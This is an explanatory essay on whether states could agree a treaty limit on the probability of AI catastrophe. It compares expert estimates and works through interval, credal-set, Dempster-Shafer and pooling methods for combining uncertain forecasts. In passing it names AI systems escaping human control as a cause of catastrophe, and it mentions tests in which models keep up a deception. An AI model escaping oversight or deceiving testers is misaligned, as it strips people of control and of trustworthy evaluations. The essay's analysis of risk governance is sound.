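# Setting a probability limit for AI catastrophe when the probability is deeply uncertain

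## Probability limits and the AI estimates they would have to use

A probability limit is the highest probability of a defined catastrophe, over a stated period, that the parties to an agreement accept. Regulators already use such limits for nuclear reactors, aircraft and bridges. Some people now propose that states agree on one for artificial intelligence (AI), as they agreed on a temperature limit for the climate. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, told the Indian news channel NDTV in 2026 that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. People worry most about human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Either could result from people using AI to make weapons, or from AI systems more capable than their makers escaping human control.

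Unlike temperature, the probability of an event that has never happened cannot be measured with an instrument, so the parties to an AI limit would have to rely on estimates. The estimates of well-informed people differ by a factor of hundreds. It is an open question whether a limit on such a quantity can bind anyone.

A usable limit needs an event, a period, a number, and a way to compare an estimate with that number. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) collects limits from many industries, and how strict each one is depends heavily on the event and the period. American reactors have a limit of one in 10,000 per year for damage to the core and one in 100,000 per year for a large release of radioactive material. An aircraft failure that would kill many people must have a probability below one in a billion per hour of flight. American bridge designers aim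 for a failure probability of about one in 4,300 over a service life of 75 years, equivalent to roughly one in 320,000 per year. Engineers can compare a real bridge with that number because they know a lot about loads and the strength of steel.

For AI, even the event that a probability limit would cover is unsettled. In *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), an interview with the German business daily Handelsblatt, Russell said that companies should have to prove their systems safe, but conceded that "safe" is hard to define exactly for AI, whereas it is fairly simple for an aircraft.

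### Russell's one in 100 million

Russell has nonetheless proposed a limit for the probability of extinction of about one in 100 million per year. He gave the figure in testimony on 2 December 2025, ahead of the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell argued that the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk from events such as asteroid impacts, and that nothing company heads and other experts have said suggests it is anywhere near that low.

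Russell reached a similar figure by comparing AI with nuclear power in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). Russell argued that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a meltdown per year, they should accept only a one in 100 million to one in a billion chance of extinction, because extinction is so much worse. Russell concluded that present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. With a limit of one in 100 million, that ratio implies a risk of 0.1% to 1% per year.

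Russell's limit depends heavily on his starting point. One in ten million is stricter than most of the nuclear limits in Zamalloa-Chion's collection. It matches the French and Russian figures for a large release, but the American figure for core damage is a thousand times looser. If Russell had started from the American figure and taken the same step down, his limit would have been between one in 100,000 and one in a million. The size of the step is also a judgement, and someone who thinks extinction is more than a hundred times worse than a meltdown would want an even stricter limit. None of this makes Russell's limit unreasonable. It is a claim about what people would tolerate, and states could negotiate this limit or another, but they could not negotiate the probability estimate that has to be compared with it.

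### How far the estimates spread

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, is the most careful comparison of opposing views. In April and May 2023, eleven people sceptical of AI risk and eleven people concerned about it spent eight weeks reading, arguing and forecasting. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The concerned group were specialists.

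Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term covered human extinction and also a collapse in which, for at least a million years starting before 2100, either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. The median estimate was initially 0.1% among sceptics and 25% among concerned participants, a 250-fold difference. Eight weeks later the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

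*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) notes that for extinction alone, a narrower event, the median superforecaster in an earlier and larger tournament gave a probability of 0.38% by the same year. The AI experts in that tournament gave a median of 3%, and the middle half of them ranged from 0.25% to 12%, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024). The tournament's superforecasters put extinction higher than the later sceptics put extinction and collapse together. No single person could consistently hold both views, because the broader event includes the narrower one. Asking a different sample of people was enough to move the answer almost fourfold.

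Most public estimates from 2026 are higher, and several don't specify the event or the period. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance that "we all die" from smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he disclaims any precision and writes that actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, but he doesn't specify when the deaths would occur. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives figures from Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Alex Turner, formerly a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave another in October, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026).

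| Whose estimate | Event | Period | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group, median at the start | Existential catastrophe due to AI | By 2100 | 0.1% | Rosenberg and colleagues |
| Concerned group, median at the start | Existential catastrophe due to AI | By 2100 | 25% | Rosenberg and colleagues |
| Superforecasters, median | Extinction due to AI | By 2100 | 0.38% | Lohn |
| AI experts, median | Extinction due to AI | By 2100 | 3% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
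| Hubinger | Human extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% | Axios |
| Turner | AI kills humanity | 10 years | One in three | EconoTimes |
| Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | Not stated | About 50% | Irving |
| Hinton | Extinction due to AI | Not stated | 10–20% | Axios |
| Amodei (in 2025) | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% | Axios |

Some estimates are more extreme. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability at 99.99%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers it "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. In the same article, Hinton calls all such numbers a wild guess. The British politician Darren Jones nevertheless cited Hubinger's estimate in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI, as Gaydio reported.

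Some of the spread comes from the wording of the question. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked their two groups about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low well-being, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned, and the 250-fold gap almost closed. So the drafters of a limit would partly determine how much the experts disagree by choosing the event and the period. But a thousand-year limit is no use to a government, and the gap is wide over the periods that governments care about.

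### Randomness, ignorance and deep uncertainty

More careful forecasting can't narrow the uncertainty because it comes from ignorance, which Lohn distinguishes from randomness. The roll of an ordinary die is random. Nobody knows which face will come up, but everybody knows the faces and can work out the odds, so probability handles it well. Now suppose you have seen only three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. You are ignorant of the other three, and no theory of dice will tell you what is on them. Asked for the probability of a star, you might extrapolate from the visible faces and answer one in three. But you can be sure only that it is at least one in six and at most four in six. A single number hides this range, so Lohn would have experts report its lower and upper bounds, called belief and plausibility, alongside their probability.

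Lohn thinks that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness. Whether a given model keeps up a deception in a test varies randomly, and researchers can measure how often it does. Repeating the test doesn't reduce their ignorance about how a society would respond to deceptive systems.

Deep uncertainty means that experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, its probabilities or the value of its outcomes. A school-leaver choosing a trade for the next forty years faces something similar. One adviser thinks technology will determine which trades survive, another thinks demography will, and they also disagree about what makes a working life good.

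The two groups in the 2023 study were in a similar position. They agreed that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the median estimates were 90% and 88%), and they could summarise each other's arguments well. But the sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Each side had trouble seeing why the other's model of the world should be the default.

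### Whether such numbers can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe cannot justify government restrictions. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do because of a forecast owes those people a justification a sceptic could follow. A forecaster could justify a probability from past cases, a theory, or a personal record of good forecasts, but they argue that none of these is available for AI catastrophe. They do not object to forecasting as a research activity.

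One way to estimate a probability is from past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, the "reference class". For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these bears on whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

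Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases, as with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, while physics and data from nuclear tests indicate how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable equation for technological progress and governance. This is a problem for Russell's comparison of AI risk with a background risk, because only the background risk has a theory behind it.

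That leaves the forecaster's track record, but no one will ever have one long enough to show whether they exaggerate small probabilities. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it, while the other rounds anything below 1% up to 1%, exaggerating rare dangers by a factor of thousands in some cases. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that to be 95% sure of the first forecaster scoring better, one would have to score about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

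Later evidence mostly supports them. After 38 short-term questions from the tournament had resolved, the organisers found that every correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk was close to zero (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*). *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) adds that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This pattern fits people seeking to confirm their beliefs where no result will soon prove them wrong.

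They also remarked that if anyone's estimates deserved some trust, it was the forecasting experts' rather than the AI experts'. Later results weaken that claim. On four questions about AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the AI experts. The superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI reached it in July 2025. Across all the resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so the results don't vindicate the AI experts' view of extinction, though they remove a reason for defaulting to the superforecasters' lower figure.

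The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government which refuses to name a probability still acts on one. Suppose a restriction on AI would cost society an amount C and would reduce the probability p of a loss L by a fraction e. On a simple cost-benefit view, the restriction is worthwhile if p × e × L is greater than C. A government that rejects it is acting as if p were smaller than C / (e × L), even if nobody has calculated that figure. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments against restricting AI development because they think it is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They also say that a 15% chance of doom is about a thousand times too high to count as techno-optimism, which implies a threshold of roughly 0.015%. A reader commenting under their essay asked how anyone can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary if nobody can estimate the risk.

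They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom, who must justify the estimate behind the limit. Russell puts it on the companies, who must show that what they build is safe. Someone completely ignorant about p could hold either position, yet the two lead to opposite policies, so much of the apparent dispute about probabilities is about who has to prove what.

The reply correctly shows that governments cannot avoid taking a position on the risk, but that is not enough to defend a probability limit. Under a treaty, one state would have to be able to tell another that its estimate is too high and that it has broken its commitment. An implicit threshold provides no evidence about p to support that claim.

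### An invented limit and four checks

Suppose that a group of states agrees to keep the probability of existential catastrophe due to AI, as Rosenberg and colleagues define it, at or below 1% per decade. This limit is hypothetical, and its only merits are that it makes the arithmetic easy and falls within the range of expert estimates, which runs from 0.1% to 25%.

Those two figures are the medians from the 2023 study, and the example treats them as if they applied to a single decade. In fact they applied to the 77 years up to 2100. Spread evenly over that time they would come to about 0.013% and 3.7% per decade, which still leaves one below the limit and one above it. (Even spreading is itself doubtful. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force in the world by 2045.)

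The disagreement would hardly matter under Russell's limit, because both medians exceed it. Even the sceptics' 0.1% is about one in 77,000 per year, more than a thousand times his limit. The invented limit is about 100,000 times looser than Russell's, and only the sceptics' median meets it, so the verdict depends on which group's estimate is used.

Waiting to see what happens would not settle it either. If the true probability were 25% per decade, three decades in four would still pass without a catastrophe, and every party could point to the quiet years as proof of good conduct. A reviewer has to examine how the parties arrived at their estimate. A promise is a reviewable commitment if an outside reviewer can find it kept or broken, using disclosed inputs and a method fixed beforehand. Four checks make this concrete:

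1. Outsiders can reproduce the result. A second team with the same inputs and the same method arrives at the same finding.
2. The result can come out as a breach. There is some finding, which could really occur, that would count against the party.
3. The assessment is repeated on a schedule, so that a party cannot pick a convenient moment for it or let it lapse.
4. A party's own conduct can change the result. What it does or stops doing makes a difference to whether it passes.

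The hypothetical limit would work poorly as written because it does not specify who makes the estimate. A panel of sceptics would report 0.1% and a panel of concerned specialists 25%, and neither could reproduce the other's finding. A state could avoid ever being found in breach by appointing its own panel. The limit also lacks a schedule, but one would be easy to add.

The check on conduct is harder to meet, because the probability depends on what the whole world does. Estimates do respond to what governments do. Of the six concerned participants who lowered theirs during the study, three gave as a reason that policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. But no single government could take credit for that change. A state could close every AI laboratory on its territory and the estimate could still rise because of work done elsewhere,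 which is one reason some proposals instead use thresholds for what an AI system can do.

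## Writing down a probability that is not known precisely

Suppose the parties settle who makes the estimate by appointing one panel with members from both camps. In the running example, the members' estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from 0.1% to 25% per decade. The panel must still report its view in some format, and every format loses part of what the members know or disagree about. The method of combining their estimates matters even more, because it alone can determine whether the result falls under the limit.

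### Intervals and credal sets

The simplest format is an interval, in this case 0.1% to 25%. Anyone who has the members' estimates can check it. But a reader can't tell from the interval whether most of the panel is near 0.1%, or whether anybody believes 5%. An interval can also be wide either because the panel has little evidence or because its evidence conflicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of two equally reliable witnesses, one of whom tells you that a coin favours heads and the other that it favours tails. You have more evidence than somebody who has heard nothing, but your interval is still wide.

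A credal set preserves more. It contains every probability distribution that the evidence allows, and each of these distributions gives a probability to every event under discussion. You can think of it as a committee whose members each have a definite opinion about everything. The lower probability of an event X is the smallest that any member p gives it, and the upper probability is the largest:

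lower(X) = min p(X)

upper(X) = max p(X)

Each member's probabilities for X and for its absence add up to one, so p(X) = 1 − p(not X). The member that gives X its largest probability must therefore be the one that gives "not X" its smallest. It follows that

upper(X) = 1 − lower(not X)

In the running example, an upper probability of 25% for a catastrophe is equivalent to a lower probability of 75% for a decade without one, so a party can't accept one figure and dispute the other.

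A credal set adds little to an interval for a single event, but it is useful when the panel considers several events at once. If you know nothing about a coin's bias, the intervals for heads and tails are both 0 to 1. Those intervals leave out the constraint that the two probabilities must add up to one, which every member of the credal set satisfies. Similarly, every member of the set makes extinction at most as likely as existential catastrophe, the broader event, but a reader with two separate intervals would have to work that out.

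An interval can arise even when nobody disagrees. Suppose the whole panel puts the chance of catastrophe from people using AI to make weapons at 0.6% per decade, and the chance of catastrophe from AI escaping control at 0.7%, but has no idea how the two are related. For any two events,

max{p(X), p(Y)} ≤ p(X or Y) ≤ min{p(X) + p(Y), 1}

So the chance of at least one of them is between 0.7%, if the less likely event happens only when the other does, and 1.3%, if they never happen together. The invented limit of 1% falls within that range. To report a single number, the panel would have to make an assumption about how the events are connected, and it has no evidence for one.

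One problem with credal sets is that evidence too weak to justify a single number also seems too weak to justify a set with an exact boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a model of belief needs only as much detail as its use demands, just as someone calculating a cannonball's path can ignore the Moon's gravity but someone calculating the tides can't.

Ranges also make it harder to reward honesty. For single probabilities, some scoring rules give forecasters their best expected score only if they report what they believe. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no rule that gives a single number as its score can do this for imprecise probabilities, so a treaty could not use such a rule to keep panel members honest about their ranges.

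### Probability boxes and distributions over probabilities

A probability box describes an uncertain quantity, such as the number of people AI will kill in a decade. For each possible number, it gives lower and upper bounds on the probability that the death toll will be no higher than that number. On a graph, the bounds form two rising curves, and the true distribution should lie between them. The curves rise more gradually when the toll is more random, and the gap between them widens when less is known about its distribution.

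This format would help parties who haven't agreed on how many deaths make a catastrophe, because they could move the threshold and read off new bounds without going back to the experts. But the box can include curves that nobody on the panel believes. Even if every expert who thinks small disasters are likely thinks large ones are likely too, a curve on which only small disasters are likely can still fit inside the box. For the invented limit, which concerns one event that either happens or doesn't, the box is just an interval again.

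The panel could instead report a distribution over probabilities, for example by putting half the weight on 0.1% and half on 25%. This records how seriously the panel takes each estimate. But if the evidence is too weak for the panel to choose between the estimates, it will usually be too weak for the panel to weight them, and the average depends heavily on the weights. Equal weights give an average of 12.55%, and the average stays under 1% only if the 25% estimate gets less than about 3.6% of the weight. Once the parties rely on the average, they have a single probability again, and with equal weights they can't tell this panel from one whose members all believe 12.55%.

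Some philosophers favour a single number even under deep uncertainty. Jon Williamson argues for stopping there rather than continuing up the "uncertainty escalator" to ranges, sets of ranges and so on. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, proposes a compromise that combines precise and imprecise probabilities, in effect a range with a best guess inside it. Using this in a treaty would preserve some of the disagreement, but the parties would have to agree on whether to compare the best guess or the upper end with the limit.

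### Belief and plausibility

Lohn, a senior fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes separating the evidence for a catastrophe from the evidence against it and recording the rest as ignorance. The mathematics is called Dempster-Shafer theory, after work by Arthur Dempster in 1967 and Glenn Shafer in 1976. People have since applied it in medicine, defence, finance and climate science (Pichon, 2025, *Introduction to belief functions*).

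A courtroom example shows how it differs from ordinary probability. Mrs Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony justifies 80% belief in his guilt but not 20% belief in his innocence, because if she is unreliable, you have learned nothing.

Lohn writes such a state of evidence as a triplet of numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the half-seen die, with one star and two blanks visible, the triplet for rolling a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and plausibility is the first plus the third. To get a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and divides the first number by the sum of the first two.

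Very different states of evidence can lead to the same probability. The concerned group's 25% could stand for [0.25, 0.75, 0] if its members know everything relevant and are fairly confident of safety, or for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] if they have hardly any evidence either way. In the second case, the plausibility of catastrophe is 99.7%.

The two groups might even have the same belief in catastrophe. The triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives the sceptics' 0.1%, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives the concerned group's 25%. The groups would then agree about the case for catastrophe, and disagree only about the case against it and about how much they don't know. Nobody can tell this from a single probability, so Lohn wants policymakers to also ask experts how certain they are that the catastrophe will happen and how certain they are that it won't. Lohn admits that the answers would still be guesses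 about something unknowable. Experts have also had less practice at giving them than at giving probabilities.

### Two experts at 15% and 20%

To show how such judgements combine, Lohn imagines two experts, one 15% confident in a catastrophe and the other 20%. The result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% represent.

Suppose they mean certainty that no catastrophe will happen. The triplets are then [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], and multiplying them out gives three amounts:

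- Both experts point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.
- Both point to safety: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
- They contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

Dempster's rule discards the contradictions and scales up what is left. Belief in catastrophe is 0.03 / (1 − 0.29), or 4.2%, and plausibility is the same because no ignorance remains. Yager's rule, a common alternative, treats the contradictions as ignorance, so belief is 3% and plausibility is 3% + 29% = 32%.

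If the remainders instead mean ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Neither expert has evidence of safety, so their evidence can't conflict and both rules give the same result. The weight on both experts being ignorant is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the remaining 0.32 supports catastrophe. Belief in catastrophe is therefore 32%, and plausibility is 100%.

If the limit were 5%, combining the same two experts' estimates by Dempster's rule would put the parties under it, while Yager's rule would give a range that extends both below and above it. If the remainders meant ignorance, the parties would be far over the limit.

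Dempster's rule gives a lower figure than either expert did because it treats their opinions as independent evidence, and in this reading any figure below 50% counts as evidence of safety. Adding more such experts lowers the result further. If three experts each said 15%, the combined figure would be 0.55%, which meets the invented limit of 1%. If the remaining 85% meant ignorance instead, the rule would produce a belief of 39%. A government that chose the size of the panel could therefore control the finding.

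AI experts' views are far from independent, because the experts read much of the same research. Lohn says neither rule suits experts who have drawn different conclusions from the same articles.

An analyst can also discount the experts' judgments. If Lohn's analyst considers both experts only 30% reliable and assigns the other 70% to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a range of 7.8% to 58% and Yager's rule gives 7.6% to 59%, so the choice of rule hardly matters. But most of the width of these ranges comes from the analyst's 30% reliability figure, which a treaty would also have to specify.

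### Pearl's objections

The computer scientist Judea Pearl made a more basic criticism of these assignments of belief, which mathematicians call belief functions. In *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), he argued that they measure the probability that the evidence proves a claim, when people usually want the probability that the claim is true. For example, an engineer deciding which part of a circuit to replace wants to know how likely each part is to be faulty. Using the probability that the evidence will prove a part faulty instead can lead to bad replacements.

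One of Pearl's examples has three prisoners, of whom exactly one is guilty, each with probability one third. The first asks the jailer to name one of the other two who is innocent, and the jailer names the second. If the third prisoner is guilty, the jailer had no choice. If the first is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how he would choose. The probability that the first prisoner is guilty could therefore be anything from zero to one half, depending on how the jailer chooses. Dempster's rule gives exactly one half for both belief and plausibility, which treats the jailer's way of choosing as known.

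Kyburg showed in *Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Evidential Updating* that intervals updated by the Dempster-Shafer method always lie within those from ordinary updating of a credal set, and may be narrower. The upper end of the interval could then fall below a probability limit without evidence to justify it.

In another example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich. Peter will guess which by tossing a coin, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's chance of winning is one half whatever the filling. But his belief that he will win, in the technical sense, is zero, because while the filling is unknown neither heads nor tails guarantees a win. If he learned the filling, his belief would rise to one half, whichever it was. Likewise, if a panel reported belief, its figure could cross the limit because somebody ran a test, whatever the result. Pearl concluded that belief functions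 could not be used directly as a basis for rational decisions.

Pearl did think they were good for describing evidence, because they match how people talk. Someone who says "I think it's true, but I'm only 20% sure" expects you to become more confident that it's true, even though 20% is less than half. The estimates from Lohn's two experts are ambiguous in this way. The expert at 20% could be offering some evidence of catastrophe and none of safety, as Pearl's speaker would be, or could be forecasting that safety is more likely.

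### Covering the experts or pooling them

Instead of using belief functions, the panel could publish a range that covers every member's estimate, so nobody would have to choose weights. But a single outlier determines each end of the range. If a new member shared Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99%, the upper end would rise from 25% to 99.99%, and adding members with moderate estimates would not lower it.

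Pooling combines the estimates into one number, most simply by averaging them. For experts who have judged the same evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling. With two equally weighted experts, the panel multiplies their probabilities of catastrophe and takes the square root, does the same with their probabilities of no catastrophe, and rescales the results to add up to one. For estimates of 0.1% and 25%, this gives 1.8%, compared with 12.6% from averaging. The parties cannot see from either figure that half the panel thinks the risk is well under the limit.

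Averaging experts' probabilities can even lose something the experts agree on. Suppose two experts agree that the failures of two safeguards are independent. One gives each failure a probability of 1/3, so both fail with probability 1/9. The other gives each failure a probability of 2/3, so both fail with probability 4/9. The averages are 1/2 for each failure and 5/18 for both, but if the failures were independent, the probability of both would be 1/4. The averaged probabilities therefore imply that the failures are linked, which neither expert believes.

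The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a proof that when members of a group differ in both their probabilities and their values, no compromise can preserve every preference they all share. Parties to an AI treaty would probably differ in both. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that sets of probabilities represent such conflicts better than a single probability does.

The table applies these methods to the running example, treating each group's median as the estimate of one expert.

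| Method | Result | Compared with a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule, remainder means safety | 0.03% | Under |
| Yager's rule, remainder means safety | 0.025% to 25.1% | On both sides |
| Either rule, remainder means ignorance | 25.1% to 100% | Over |
| Covering both estimates | 0.1% to 25% | On both sides |
| Logarithmic pooling, equal weights | 1.8% | Over |
| Simple average | 12.6% | Over |

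The estimates are the same in every row, so the choice of method alone can decide whether the parties have kept their promise. If they choose the method after seeing the estimates, they can pick one that gives the verdict they want. Two review teams using different methods could also reach opposite findings from the same inputs without either making a mistake, and the limit would then fail the check that outsiders can reproduce the result.

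The treaty therefore has to fix the method before the estimates come in, including the weights and what an expert's remainder means, as well as how members join the panel. Under logarithmic pooling with equal weights, a panel of five sceptics and five concerned members would report 1.8%, but a panel of seven sceptics and three concerned members would report 0.57%.

### Whether a range can be rational

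Some philosophers object to ranges on principle, arguing that a perfectly rational person has one exact probability for everything. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) starts with a case that seems to show the opposite. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary, and thinking faster wouldn't help, because the evidence is too thin.

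Several theorists have concluded that one should not have an exact probability. The statistician Peter Walley held that beliefs based on little information should be indeterminate, and that a model of them should therefore be imprecise. Levi, in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, distinguished this indeterminacy from the difficulty of measuring someone's opinion exactly. A person may know exactly what they believe and still decline to give a number because the evidence doesn't warrant one.

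The philosopher James Joyce pointed out that a single probability does not show how much evidence supports it. If you know that a coin is fair and have watched it land heads in about half of a hundred tosses, your probability of heads should be one half. If you know nothing about a coin, you may also choose one half by symmetry, but you have almost no evidence for that number. Joyce would represent the unknown coin's probability of heads by the whole range from zero to one.

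Defenders of exact probabilities reply that they can represent the difference too. One more toss would barely change your opinion of the familiar coin but would change your opinion of the unknown one a lot. A treaty panel that insisted on a single number could also publish how much particular new evidence would change that number.

Elga's argument for exact probabilities uses two bets on a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. You know you will be offered both bets, one after the other, and will learn nothing about H in between. Accepting both guarantees a profit of $5, so rejecting both is foolish.

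Someone who has an exact probability for H and cares only about money never rejects both. They accept A if their probability is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions. But suppose your probability is the range from 10% to 80%. Some probabilities in that range support accepting A and others support rejecting it, so it seems that you may do either. The same is true of B. You may therefore reject both and give up a certain $5.

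You could avoid this by betting according to the midpoint of your range, 45%. You would then pay at most $45 for a ticket worth $100 if H is true. But Elga doubts that evidence too thin to justify an exact probability can justify an exact price. Another way out is a rule that anyone who has rejected A must accept B. Elga objects that B has the same consequences for someone who was never offered A, and that person would be free to reject it.

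Critics found gaps in the argument. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that someone who chooses the action with the best worst-case expected value, and foresees their own later choices, will accept both bets. But this rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, found another rule that handles the bets correctly, but then constructed a more elaborate puzzle that is harder for defenders of probability ranges to solve. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

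The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if no good decision rule existed, probability ranges could still accurately describe what people believe. This reply is less satisfactory for a treaty than for philosophy, because a state that has promised to act on a range needs a rule for doing so, and a series of choices that each look permissible could still add up to a bad policy.

But the parties can proceed before philosophers settle whether one person's probability can be a range. Elga argues that each rational person has an exact probability, but he says this doesn't require two people with the same evidence to have the same one. A sceptic at exactly 0.1% and a concerned specialist at exactly 25% could both meet his standard, and their panel would still have to decide what to write down.

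## Choosing which figure must stay under the limit

Even a panel with fixed members and a fixed method may report a distribution over probabilities rather than a single number. The parties then have to choose which figure from that distribution must stay under the limit.

### Median, mean, percentile and upper probability

The panel thinks the risk is as likely to be above the median as below it. The mean is the sum of the possible probabilities, each multiplied by its weight. The 95th percentile is more cautious, because the panel gives only 5% of the weight to anything higher. The upper probability does not depend on the weights.

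The strictest commitment uses the upper probability. If C is the catastrophe and L is the limit, the parties promise that

max P(C) ≤ L, with P ranging over the whole credal set

In optimisation, a requirement that a bad outcome have at most a certain probability is a chance constraint. If it has to hold for every distribution in a set, it is a distributionally robust chance constraint. A government could use one to screen its options. Writing P(C | x) for the probability of catastrophe if the government adopts policy x, the policy would be permissible only if

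max P(C | x) ≤ L

To see how much the choice of figure matters, suppose the panel's distribution is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve. This shape suits a quantity that people know only to within a factor of ten or a hundred. Let the median be 0.1% and the 95th percentile 3%. On a bell curve the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

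σ = ln(3 / 0.1) / 1.645 ≈ 2.07

and the mean is

median × exp(σ² / 2) ≈ 0.1% × 8.5 ≈ 0.85%

The median and the mean are under the invented limit of 1%, while the 95th percentile is three times the limit. Now suppose the panel becomes less sure, so that its median stays the same but its 95th percentile rises to 10%. Then σ is about 2.8, and the mean rises to about 5%, which is also over the limit.

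A lognormal curve gives a little weight to probabilities above 100%, which are impossible. Counting those as 100% lowers the two means to 0.80% and 2.5% but doesn't change the verdicts. The table also includes a panel of ten equally weighted experts.

| Figure | Lognormal, 95th percentile 3% | Lognormal, 95th percentile 10% | Nine experts at 0.1%, one at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% (under) | 0.1% (under) | 0.1% (under) |
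| Mean | 0.85% (under) | 5% (over) | 2.6% (over) |
| 95th percentile | 3% (over) | 10% (over) | 25% (over) |
| Upper probability | 100% (over) | 100% (over) | 25% (over) |

The upper probability is 100% for both lognormal curves because they give some weight to every level of risk, however high. Parties who wanted to use the upper probability would first have to agree where to cut off each curve.

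The median suits parties who don't want one extreme expert to decide the result, but it hardly reflects how much danger the higher estimates imply. A panel that gave 51% of the weight to a risk of 0.1% and 49% to certain catastrophe would pass, because its median would be 0.1%. The median is also unstable when the panel splits into two camps. With six sceptics at 0.1% and five concerned members at 25%, the median is 0.1%. If one sceptic switches to 25%, the median jumps to 25%.

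A high percentile can be a more lenient test than the mean, even though it seems safer, because it doesn't depend on how high the estimates above it are. If the panel gave 96% of the weight to a risk of 0.1% and 4% to certain catastrophe, the 95th percentile would be 0.1% and the mean 4.1%.

### Why the probability of a single event is the mean

The mean has a better claim than the others to be the probability of catastrophe. Imagine two urns with a thousand balls each. One has a single black ball and the other has 250. Somebody tosses a coin to choose an urn, and you draw one ball. If you played this game many times, you would draw a black ball 12.55% of the time, which is the mean of 0.1% and 25%. That is also your probability of drawing one if you play only once. In general, if risk p₁ has weight w₁, risk p₂ has weight w₂ and so on, then

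P(C) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, argued in a 2022 essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, that such means mislead people about AI. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in the subject, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They estimated the probability of each of six steps that would together lead to catastrophe from an AI system out of human control, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). The lowest average was 57%, for the step in which such systems grow until they permanently disempower nearly everyone. The highest was 97%, for the step in which people have strong incentives to build and use them. Multiplying the six averages gives 18.7%. When Bates asked for the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2%.

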